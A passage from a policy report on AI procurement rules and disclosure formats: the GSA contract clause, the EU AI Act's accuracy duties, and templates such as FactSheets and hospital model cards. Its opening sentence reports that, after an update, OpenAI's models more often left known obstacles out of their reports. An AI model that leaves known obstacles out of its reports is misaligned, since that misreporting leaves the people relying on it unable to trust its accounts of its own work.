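For example, after OpenAI's November update, its models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If a contractor had switched to GPT-6.2, read the model's system card the same day, and judged the change material, it would have had a week to tell its agency.

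However, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may not hear about it until staff have been using the worse version for months. A contractor that does little testing will also identify few changes. Suppose it finds four errors in 200 claims before an update and eight in 200 claims after. The error rate may have doubled, or the difference may be chance, so the contractor could honestly conclude that it had not identified a change.

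Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old model and its successor for a minimum period (30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one). GSA's first draft set the same periods but did not define a major or minor version. Version numbers may not be a good guide to the difference, since GPT-6.2 looks from its number like a minor update to GPT-6.

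An exception applies when another company controls the retirement date. The contractor then has five business days to pass on that company's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. The agency can still get more than 30 days' notice. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A contractor would have had to tell its agency by October 7, 54 days before the retirement. If a developer gave three weeks' notice, the agency would get much less than 30 days.

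The right to test is probably the government's most valuable right for detecting confident failures. The government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. It can test the live product with the settings its staff use, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply tools for the tests. The results therefore include the effects of the host, the prompts and the retrieval software, which a developer's published score leaves out. The benefits agency could run several hundred old claims with known outcomes through the assistant and count the errors separately for typed and handwritten files.

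It would have to build that test itself. An automated test can check a date or a sum against the right answer, but it is much less reliable at judging whether a summary of a medical history leaves out something important.

Agencies can also get a record of what the system did, including which model handled a request, which sources it retrieved and which intermediate steps it took. This record would help an employee trace a wrong figure to a misread document, once somebody has noticed the error. It covers only steps that the system performs and records. If a required function doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor may develop it on a best-effort basis.

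### How the clause changed

GSA published two drafts before the final text, and the accuracy duty became stricter and then looser. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the second draft, from June 17.

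| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities, including tools the contractor uses in its own work | When a language model processes government data, except in common commercial products or for incidental use | When the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature |
| Accuracy and the other principles | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows them | The contractor must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy; most references to the principles removed |
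| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Reasonable costs, with a cap set by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

Some of the March terms came out of a dispute over how the government may use AI models, which had little to do with accuracy. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the draft to the government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had objected to letting the government use its models for any lawful purpose, and GSA put a similar permission in the draft. GSA also wrote that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's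 discretionary policies.

One of the better ways to reduce confident failures is to set an assistant to withhold an answer when its confidence falls below a cut-off. Under that second term, a contracting officer could have treated a vendor's cut-off as a discretionary policy and the withheld answer as a forbidden refusal. GSA removed both terms in June.

The June draft's accuracy requirement, by contrast, was too strict. No contractor can ensure that a language model is truthful when even Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest public models, gets about a fifth of AA-Omniscience's closed-book questions wrong. GSA was right to soften the duty, but it chose a duty of effort when it could have required contractors to report how often the system is wrong, which they are able to do.

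GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule. Many objections concerned foreign components, data ownership and the unbiased AI principles, but two directly concerned what a buyer can learn about errors.

Contractors' first objection was that they can't obtain the information GSA wanted from them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that most firms that would sign such a contract build on another company's model and have little power to make the developer disclose anything. It asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a developer refuses to cooperate. Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted GSA to limit the clause largely to developers. Pullin and colleagues noted that a developer may not know its model is part of a federal contract.

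This objection is strong for facts that only the developer has, such as how it trained the model or how the model scored before release. It is much weaker for the finished product, because a vendor can run 500 claims through its own assistant and count the mistakes without OpenAI's permission. GSA's final text partly addresses the objection. It requires best efforts in vetting subcontractors and extends the clause only to those that handle government data, but the contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

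The software alliance also objected to secret tests designed by the government and asked for widely available evaluation methods instead. The objection is reasonable, because a contractor can't fix or dispute a failure on questions it has never seen. But a developer can train on a public test, which makes a high score weak evidence. The June draft had a sensible compromise. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would have had to share enough information for a contractor to understand a finding of non-compliance and correct the problem. In the final clause, GSA kept the government's right to choose its own tests.

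*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported mostly relieved reactions to the final text. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who was glad that most mentions of the unbiased AI principles were gone and thought the change reflected how unworkable they were. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the clause a significant improvement but warned that an official could still use the accuracy duty to put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean almost anything. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, still saw terms that might keep technology companies out of the federal market.

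None of them is reported to have asked for error rates. The argument over the clause was mainly about politics, data and liability, so the clause probably lacks detail on errors more because people overlooked them than because vendors campaigned successfully to withhold the figures.

### The rules against the four questions

If a vendor complied with everything, the benefits agency would have these answers to the four questions from the first section.

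| Question | M-26-04 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the condition under which errors rise? | Only if the developer's card does; optionally, ambiguous questions | Only negative effects of a change, in the seven-day notice |
| Does it give the error rate there? | Optionally, through benchmark scores | No, but the agency can measure it |
| Does it cover doubt or abstention? | Optionally, through the model's instructions | A duty to acknowledge uncertainty, without figures |
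| Does it identify the version and setup? | Partly: the card, and optionally the vendor's changes to the model | Partly: records of which model answered, notices of changes, tests of the deployed system |

The government does best on the fourth question, where its rights go well beyond those in the hosts' documents covered in the previous section. On the second and third, it relies on what developers choose to publish and on agencies' own tests. Vought's memo does not require calibration data or error rates by condition, and the accounts of the final clause by Wiley, Will and Zava do not describe such a requirement either.

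GSA's March draft clause came closest to requiring vendors to disclose failure conditions. Contractors would have had to provide documentation of known limitations, "truthfulness concerns, and performance metrics" on request. The draft covered only existing commercial documentation, so a contractor that had never measured its error rate on handwritten claims would have had no figure to provide. Under the final clause, the government can still request documentation and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles.

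GSA could still ask for more in formal rulemaking. In its memo on the deviation, it promised a public comment period when that process begins, but it had announced no dates by early October, and on November 27 Zava still described the rulemaking as upcoming. GSA also planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts that agencies order from, in an update scheduled for November 6. By the start of December, the clause had been in force for only six weeks, too short a time to judge how contracting officers will use it.

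Agencies can seek error rates without waiting for the rulemaking. In a footnote, Vought allows them to use vendors' disclosures to compare bids, as long as the solicitation lists the relevant factors. The benefits agency could announce that it will score bidders on their error rates for typed and handwritten files, and on how many of those errors their assistants flag. This would give bidders that haven't measured these rates a reason to do so.

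## What European law and other public buyers require

The European Union's AI Act will require vendors of some AI systems to tell customers how accurate a system is and what makes it less accurate. American federal rules have no such requirement. The duty starts only in December 2027, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it by 16 months. The duty also doesn't cover most of the AI that businesses buy.

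In the Act, the *provider* of a finished system is usually the vendor, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as the insurer. The provider of a *general-purpose model*, which can do many kinds of task, is its developer.

### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's main disclosure duties concern *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit checks and law enforcement. Article 13 requires these systems to come with instructions for use that state the accuracy a customer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it.

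The last phrase is very close to the definition of a failure condition. A vendor that knows its hiring software misreads two-column CVs has to tell the employer. The instructions must also describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs. Article 15 repeats that the instructions must declare accuracy levels and metrics, and requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life.

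A vendor could still comply without telling the employer much. For example, its instructions could give an accuracy of 93% and say that two-column CVs may reduce it. They would name the condition and give an accuracy level, but the employer couldn't tell whether accuracy on those CVs was 90% or 40%. Article 13 doesn't expressly require a separate rate for each condition, though a regulator might ask for more because the article also requires instructions to be "complete".

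The vendor also chooses the metric. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the software rejects 40 of those 100 and lets through 30 applicants who aren't qualified. With 70 mistakes, its accuracy is 93%, yet it has rejected 40% of the qualified applicants. A regulator could reasonably decide that the 40% is one of the "relevant" metrics Article 15 requires, but the article doesn't specify whether it is.

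Neither article mentions calibration or abstention. The closest requirement is to give customers, where applicable, information that helps them interpret the output. If the software attaches a confidence score to each candidate, this information could include how often a score of 90% is right.

Article 13 also refers to "known and foreseeable" circumstances that affect accuracy, but "known or foreseeable" circumstances that create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Read literally, the first phrase lets a vendor leave out a problem that it should have foreseen but never looked for. The legislators probably didn't mean that. They seem to have treated the phrases as interchangeable, because Recital 72, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, uses "known and foreseeable" for the risks too (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text). Until a court rules on it,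 though, a vendor that has done little testing can cite the wording of Article 13 to justify limited disclosure.

### Most business purchases fall outside

The Act's high-risk category has two parts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

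Annex III's entry for insurance covers only systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals' life and health policies. An insurer would therefore be entitled to Article 13 instructions for a tool that sets health premiums but not for its household claims assistant, even if both run on the same model. Annex III also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so a European benefits agency would be entitled to instructions for a system it used that way.

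Software for drafting emails, summarising meetings, writing code, searching contracts or answering customers' questions normally falls outside the category. So does a law firm's research tool, since the entry on justice is about courts and dispute resolution. The legal products that Magesh and colleagues tested would not have needed Article 13 instructions, however often they hallucinated. Other transparency rules have applied since August 2026, but they require telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated material, and do not cover errors.

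Even a product for one of the Annex III uses is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The vendor makes that assessment itself and must document it, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. A buyer could ask for it too.

A buyer can also bring a system into the high-risk category by accident. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. If the insurer started using a general office assistant to set health premiums, it would have to write the Article 13 instructions for a product it didn't build.

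Article 25, as amended by the European Union's Digital Omnibus, requires the original vendor to tell a buyer that becomes the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", hand over technical documentation and give targeted access for testing. This is the most direct wording on failure in any of the rules discussed here, and a vendor that breaches the duty can be fined. However, the duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor can do this with one sentence in its terms of use, and a cautious legal department will probably add it.

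The amended article also requires the vendor of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, including the model's developer, that specifies the information and technical access they will provide. This part is harder to avoid. A hiring-software company that builds on an OpenAI model could use the negotiation to ask for error figures.

### What developers must tell vendors

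For the insurer's claims assistant, the duties on developers of general-purpose models are more useful. They apply whether or not the finished product is high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus did not delay them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out.

Article 53 requires a developer to give firms that build on its model enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to protection for trade secrets. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, licence, architecture and size, the formats it accepts, and the data used to train and test it. The annex does not list test results, error rates or areas where the model performs poorly.

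The same article requires the developer to keep a record of the model's testing and "the results of its evaluation". The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can request that record, but a vendor has no right to it. The vendor can argue that Annex XII is only a minimum, and that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how often it fails. That reading seems right to me, but a developer will prefer to disclose only what the annex lists.

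The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, turns these lists into a *Model Documentation Form*. Tick boxes show whether each item goes to the AI Office, national authorities or vendors. The form has a field for the energy used in training, reported to two significant figures, but none for limitations, error rates or calibration.

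Two fields come close to requiring the developer to name what the model does badly. The developer describes the model's uses in about 200 words in one field, and the types of system that can contain it in up to 300 words in the other. But it can list either the intended uses or the restricted ones, and either the suitable systems or the unsuitable ones, so it can complete both fields without naming any weakness.

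The code is more helpful to a vendor that asks questions. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers promise to supply further information that a vendor needs to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product, normally within 14 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. A claims-software vendor could ask Anthropic for its closed-book results on each of the 41 topics, or ask OpenAI how many of the flagged conversations in its hallucination test were about insurance. The developer could refuse on the grounds that the figures are confidential or that the vendor doesn't need them, but it would have to give a reason.

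The promise covers only firms that intend to build the model into a system. This includes insurers that develop their own assistants, as many in Europe do, and they can send the request directly to the model's developer. An insurer that buys a finished assistant isn't covered, but it can ask bidders to send the request and share the reply.

Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the code as of January 2026, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. They still have to follow the Act, but Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A vendor that uses a small open model to read invoices may therefore get no documentation from its developer.

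### The timetable and the missing standards

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 15 and 25 for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

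Many systems already on the market won't have to comply in 2027, because the high-risk rules apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. The Digital Omnibus explains that the date of the first sale also applies to every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it in 2031 without Article 13 instructions, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The 2030 deadline protects public authorities from this, but not private employers.

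For products built on language models, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the underlying model can alter the error rate on every task, so there is a good case for counting it. But a vendor could argue that the design is the surrounding software and the model is a replaceable part. An employer buying such a tool in 2028 should ask when the vendor first sold it and whether the vendor considers it exempt.

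The EU said a main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. These *harmonised standards* turn the Act's general requirements into methods engineers can follow, and a vendor that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. They could settle, for example, whether a hiring-software vendor must report the share of qualified applicants it rejects. Until the standards are ready, Article 15 only requires the Commission to "encourage" others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

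In July 2026 the EU told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in good time and set deadlines for some guidance, including 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety rules and 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale. Neither covers how to report accuracy. The duties start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, so if the standards are late again, vendors will have to choose their own metrics unless the EU postpones the duties a second time.

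### Objections to the European approach

Cost is the most common complaint. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That is a lot for a small firm with one customer, but even the higher figure is only about €800 per customer for a vendor with 50. The estimate covers compliance as a whole, and telling customers about test results should be one of the cheaper parts, since the vendor has to test the system anyway. The EU has also promised smaller companies a simplified form for technical documentation.

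Others object that the terms are vague. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define those three terms. "Foreseeable" is just as vague. Handwritten invoices are foreseeable for a claims tool, but it is less clear whether a hospital redesigning its discharge form is.

Under the Act, two vendors can each declare "95% accuracy" and mean different things, so a buyer can't compare them until somebody fixes the definition or makes both vendors spell theirs out. The Act's defenders can reply that no single definition of accuracy would suit a credit score, a CV screener and a medical scanner, and that European product-safety law has relied on "foreseeable" for decades. *Recital 74* ties the required level of accuracy to a system's purpose and the state of the art. This is a fair defence of the duty to be accurate enough, which somebody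 has to judge case by case, but a weaker defence of the disclosure rules.

The delay has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only bought time instead of fixing this. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The European Parliament says in its press release *AI Act* (2026) that the changes help companies comply and keep the law's main provisions.

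For buyers, the delay was probably broader than necessary. A vendor may well need a standard to show that its accuracy is "appropriate", but it doesn't need one to report what it tested, how it counted mistakes and which inputs caused problems. The EU could have kept the August 2026 date for that part of Article 13 and postponed the rest.

### Model clauses and other public buyers

In the meantime, public bodies in Europe can ask for accuracy figures by contract. A group of procurement specialists working with the Commission wrote model clauses for buying AI and updated them in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns the Act's requirements into promises by the supplier, with details of the system in annexes. The light version, for other systems, suits a purchase like the claims assistant.

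The clauses are voluntary, and private companies can use them too. They don't cover payment, liability or acceptance of the finished product, so the buyer has to attach them to a fuller contract. If the supplier enters only "95%" for accuracy, the buyer can't check whether the supplier has kept that binding promise.

The United Kingdom relies more on publication. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish records of algorithmic tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The template has fields for a model's performance and the risks of using it. Departments fill it in themselves, so those that bought their tool have a reason to ask the vendor for figures, which other buyers can read for free once they are published. An insurer considering the same document reader as a government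 department could start with that department's record, though the insurer's files will differ from the department's.

Canada emphasizes testing more. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support federal administrative decisions about people and businesses. Departments must test such a system before launch and monitor its results afterwards. If the software is proprietary, they must secure the right to access and test it. The American GSA clause includes a similar testing right, and in both cases the government has to do the testing itself.

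California's order is less useful for this purpose. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on March 30, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. According to *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the certifications concern illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. They don't cover accuracy, so a vendor could have excellent policies on all three subjects and still sell an assistant that gets one benefit claim in ten wrong.

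Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. The 120 days ended on July 28. NationGraph's *California's AI Procurement Clock Ran Out and the RFPs Started Pouring In* counted nine AI-related tenders in the 30 days to August 27, compared with a monthly average of 2.8 over the previous year, and linked the rise to the deadline. It calls this a deadline for publishing requirements, but the order asks only for recommendations to the governor, so the deadline's passing doesn't show that vendors now have to certify anything. The rise could also have other causes, such as the start of the state's budget year on July 1.

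### The wording compared

The table applies the four questions from the first section to each rule.

| Rule | Main wording or duty | Names the condition? | Gives the error rate there? | Covers doubt or abstention? | Identifies version and setup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Expected accuracy and "known and foreseeable circumstances" | Yes | Not expressly: a level of accuracy, but no rate for each condition | Only through help with interpreting outputs | Partly: the system tested and changes planned in advance |
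| AI Act, amended Article 25 | "Known limitations and failure modes" | Yes, unless the vendor has ruled out high-risk use | No, but the new provider gets access for testing | No | Partly: technical documentation |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | "Good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" | Not specifically | No | No | Partly: the model, not the vendor's product |
| Code of Practice | A form, plus further information on request | Only on request | Only on request | Only on request | Partly: the model and its public versions |
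| EU model clauses | The Act's requirements as contract terms | If the parties write it in | If the parties write it in | If the parties write it in | If the parties write it in |
| UK recording standard | A public record of performance and risks | Depends on the department | Depends on the department | Not specifically | Partly: a description of the tool |
| Canadian directive | Testing, monitoring and access to proprietary software | No, but the department can find out | No, but the department can measure it | No, but the department can measure it | Yes, for the system the department tests |
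| California order | Companies "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" | No | No | No | No |

European law requires less disclosure of uncertainty than the American memo and contract clause, which call for models to acknowledge uncertainty but don't require figures. If a hiring tool reported 95% confidence in every ranking but was right 80% of the time, Articles 13 and 15 would require its vendor to declare the 80%. They don't expressly require the vendor to warn the employer that the 95% is wrong.

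## Standard formats for disclosing errors and weak domains

If 20 insurers each send their own questions to the same ten vendors, the vendors have to write 200 sets of answers, and the insurers will struggle to compare them. With a standard form, the vendors would write only ten sets. Governments, companies and researchers have designed several such forms, and two have been tried in practice. American cities and counties collect one from their AI vendors, and since 2025 a federal rule has required suppliers of hospital software to provide the other.

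### The FactSheet, from IBM to local government

In 2019 IBM researchers proposed a *FactSheet* for AI services, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card at about the same time. It describes a model, while a FactSheet describes a service for sale, which is closer to what an insurer buys.

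The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, adapted the idea for purchasing. Its *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open questions. Sacramento County's copy, the *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, includes a "Poor Conditions" field in which the vendor describes where the system performs badly, which errors it can make and "what conditions make those errors more likely". This is almost exactly the first of the four questions from the first section. Other fields cover the test data, current performance and how a customer can monitor performance after installation.

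The form has no field for the version tested or the test date, although the vendor must explain how often it updates the product and whether customers can stay on the old model. The form also has no field for whether the system indicates uncertainty or declines to answer.

The county attaches a sample, which it credits to IBM, for an invented company's audio classifier. These are some of the answers:

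| Field | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs | The five most likely kinds of sound, with a probability for each |
| Performance | Mean average precision 0.357; area under the curve 0.968 |
| Optimal conditions | One or two kinds of sound; a clear recording |
| Poor conditions | More than two kinds of sound; a noisy recording |
| Bias | Training data mostly voice and music; effect not evaluated |
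| Updates | Usually yearly; customers who refuse the new model lose access |

An insurer that wanted to sort recorded calls would learn that noise is a failure condition, but not whether it raises the error rate slightly or makes the product useless. The two performance scores combine all recordings and give opposite impressions. The area under the curve (the AUROC from the second section) is 0.968, which is close to perfect, while the mean average precision is 0.357. Mean average precision falls when false alarms outnumber real finds, which happens easily with rare sounds, so it is probably closer to the experience of someone who has to check the results.

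The classifier also gives a probability with each prediction. The insurer could use these probabilities to send doubtful clips to a person, but only if they are reasonably well calibrated, and the form has no question about calibration.

One answer in the sample seems to come from a different product. Asked how an agency can report poor performance, the invented company describes a web portal that shows the system's effect on "transit performance". If this got into the official sample unnoticed, a procurement officer reading 30 completed forms could easily miss something similar.

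### What vendors wrote in the form

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scores 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and draws on interviews with 19 people from vendors and public bodies. Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. But 21 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number.

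The numbers vendors supplied were often hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none of the reported tests used a public dataset. Another vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70–90% reduction in the time staff spend writing reports, which doesn't show how many of the reports contain mistakes. Asked about poor conditions, one vendor replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case".

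How the coalition handles the forms helps explain these answers. It keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, so customers may first learn about a product from its form, and several vendors told the researchers they treated the form as a chance to stand out. A vendor that admits to an 11% error rate on handwritten invoices will look worse than a competitor that claims "high accuracy". The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete, so a vague answer passes.

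The sample is small compared with the hundreds of vendors that have used the form. It may also overstate how much vendors in general disclose, because firms that join a coalition on AI governance are probably more willing than most to do so. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on audits, trials and tests for the evaluation. For the vendor whose results "totally depend on the use case", the insurer's next step is to describe its use and ask for results on 200 claims.

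### Compulsory disclosure in American hospitals

Vendors can decline to fill in a voluntary form. The main trial of compulsory disclosure was HTI-1, a rule finalised in late 2023 by the US health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

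The rule covered developers of certified records software, which hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*, these developers support care at more than 96% of hospitals, and Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft rule.

From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes" for the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

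The list covers the first of the four questions well and the second partly. Epic, for example, could have put its warning about sepsis scores from a patient's first hour under known limits. But a hospital would still not have known how many false alarms to expect among its own patients. No entry in the summary specifically covers calibration or abstention. The developer also had to give the information to users of the software rather than to the public, so a hospital comparing products before buying probably still had to ask for it.

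In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and drop the AI disclosures, by then known as "model cards". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label.

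ONC finalised the rule on October 26, 2026. It removed only 14 criteria, considerably fewer than it had planned (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still eliminated the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the changes take effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, and a few on January 1, 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The disclosure duty will therefore have lasted about two years.

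The repeal is weak evidence that compulsory disclosure doesn't work. ONC argued that nobody had demonstrated a clinical benefit, which doesn't show that the cards were incomplete or unused. Clinical benefit is also a narrow test, because a card could help the committee that chooses a hospital's sepsis tool even if no nurse ever opened it. A fair assessment would have to cover how complete the entries were, how often clinicians read them, and whether any hospital restricted or rejected a tool because of a card. Developers also knew for almost half of the trial that ONC wanted to abolish the cards, so they had little reason to improve them. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show that the cards were expensive.

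Hospitals can still ask for similar information. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, designed a voluntary model card with the HTI-1 attributes in mind. It has sections for the version, known risks, unsuitable settings, and results on usefulness, fairness and safety. A developer could report calibration with those results, but the card has no separate field for it.

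### Newer designs

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, want vendors to keep a system card up to date after release. The card would cover intended use, the model and data, performance, and known limits and biases. Its main novelty is an identifier for each safety hazard, modelled on the numbers that security teams use to track software flaws. If a claims assistant keeps reading 03/04 as March 4 in European files, the vendor could number the problem and later record the fix, and the insurer could check whether its own version includes that fix. This would work well for a specific, repairable fault, but less well for a general tendency to be wrong in 5% of summaries, which no single update will fix.

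*Fairness Cards*, from Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, cover bias rather than factual errors, but they deal directly with abstention. A tester has to define what counts as a refusal, state whether the results include refusals, and report the refusal rate for each group of people. An insurer could ask for the same details for each type of document.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published test results and arranges them in a common format, so developers don't have to complete another form. The software links each score to a family of tests, a particular test in that family, a part of that test and a scoring rule. A buyer who sees that a model scored 99% on "MATH" can find out which set of problems was used and who ran the test. The same structure could show a score for insurance law separately from one for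 law in general, if somebody has published the insurance score.

Reuel and colleagues also applied the format to 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, and found large gaps in reporting. Of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompt or sampling setting. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. The insurer can use Evaluation Cards to spot such gaps, but the cards cover models rather than the product it is buying.

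NIST, the US standards institute, has the most detailed design for a standard format. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a draft published in July, which NIST intends to revise and submit to the committees that write international standards. NIST considered comments received by September 16, and the next revision may be the final one. Following the standard would be voluntary.

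The draft has fields for much of what an insurer needs: a version number, known failure modes, results for separate tasks, performance by group or condition, limits found in testing, incidents and a change log. It has no field for calibration or abstention. The "uncertainty estimates" field describes how stable a test result is, not the model's confidence in its answers.

Most of these fields can stay empty. In the draft's default profile, a ready-made set of fields, the developer must always identify and briefly describe the model and give the document a version number. Other items are compulsory only in certain cases, such as a licence when outsiders can use the model. Test results are recommended but not required, so a card with no error rates would still conform to the standard.

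However, the draft allows any organisation to write its own profile and make optional fields compulsory. An association of insurers, for example, could publish a profile that requires error rates for typed, scanned and handwritten documents. The draft also requires developers to put any information they publish that matches a field in that field. Buyers would no longer have to search for the same facts under dozens of different headings, a problem that *AI Transparency Atlas* found in existing cards.

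NIST's draft covers only datasets and models, so its biggest omission is the finished system. It doesn't count even the filters that check a model's output as part of the model. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the Center's objection that many serious risks come from how components interact and that researchers have already proposed frameworks for documenting systems. The objection is convincing for a buyer, because even a perfect card for the language model won't reveal errors that start in the text-recognition step.

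### The formats compared

| Format | Error rates by condition | Weak domains or conditions | Calibration or abstention | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet, based on IBM's | Partly: performance, with no breakdown required | Yes | No | No, only update practices |
| HTI-1 attributes | Partly: performance and validation | Yes: known risks and limits | No separate item | Partly: maintenance plans |
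| Coalition for Health AI card | Partly: results with a description of the test data | Yes | No separate field | Yes |
| Red Hat researchers' system card | Partly: performance of the system | Yes | No separate category | Partly: a record of fixed flaws |
| Fairness Cards | Yes, for bias in different groups | Only for bias | Yes: refusals | Yes |
| Evaluation Cards | Yes, where somebody has published them | Only through low scores | Only if published as a score | Partly: the model, often without settings |
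| NIST draft, default profile | Optional | Recommended in some cases | No | Recommended when outsiders can use the model |

Nearly every format has a place for known weaknesses, and most have one for performance. But they lack a field for performance on each known weakness, so a vendor can list handwriting as a weakness in one field and report 96% accuracy in another without giving the accuracy on handwriting. The European Commission's documentation form for general-purpose models has no field for either limitations or error rates.

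### What a standard could achieve

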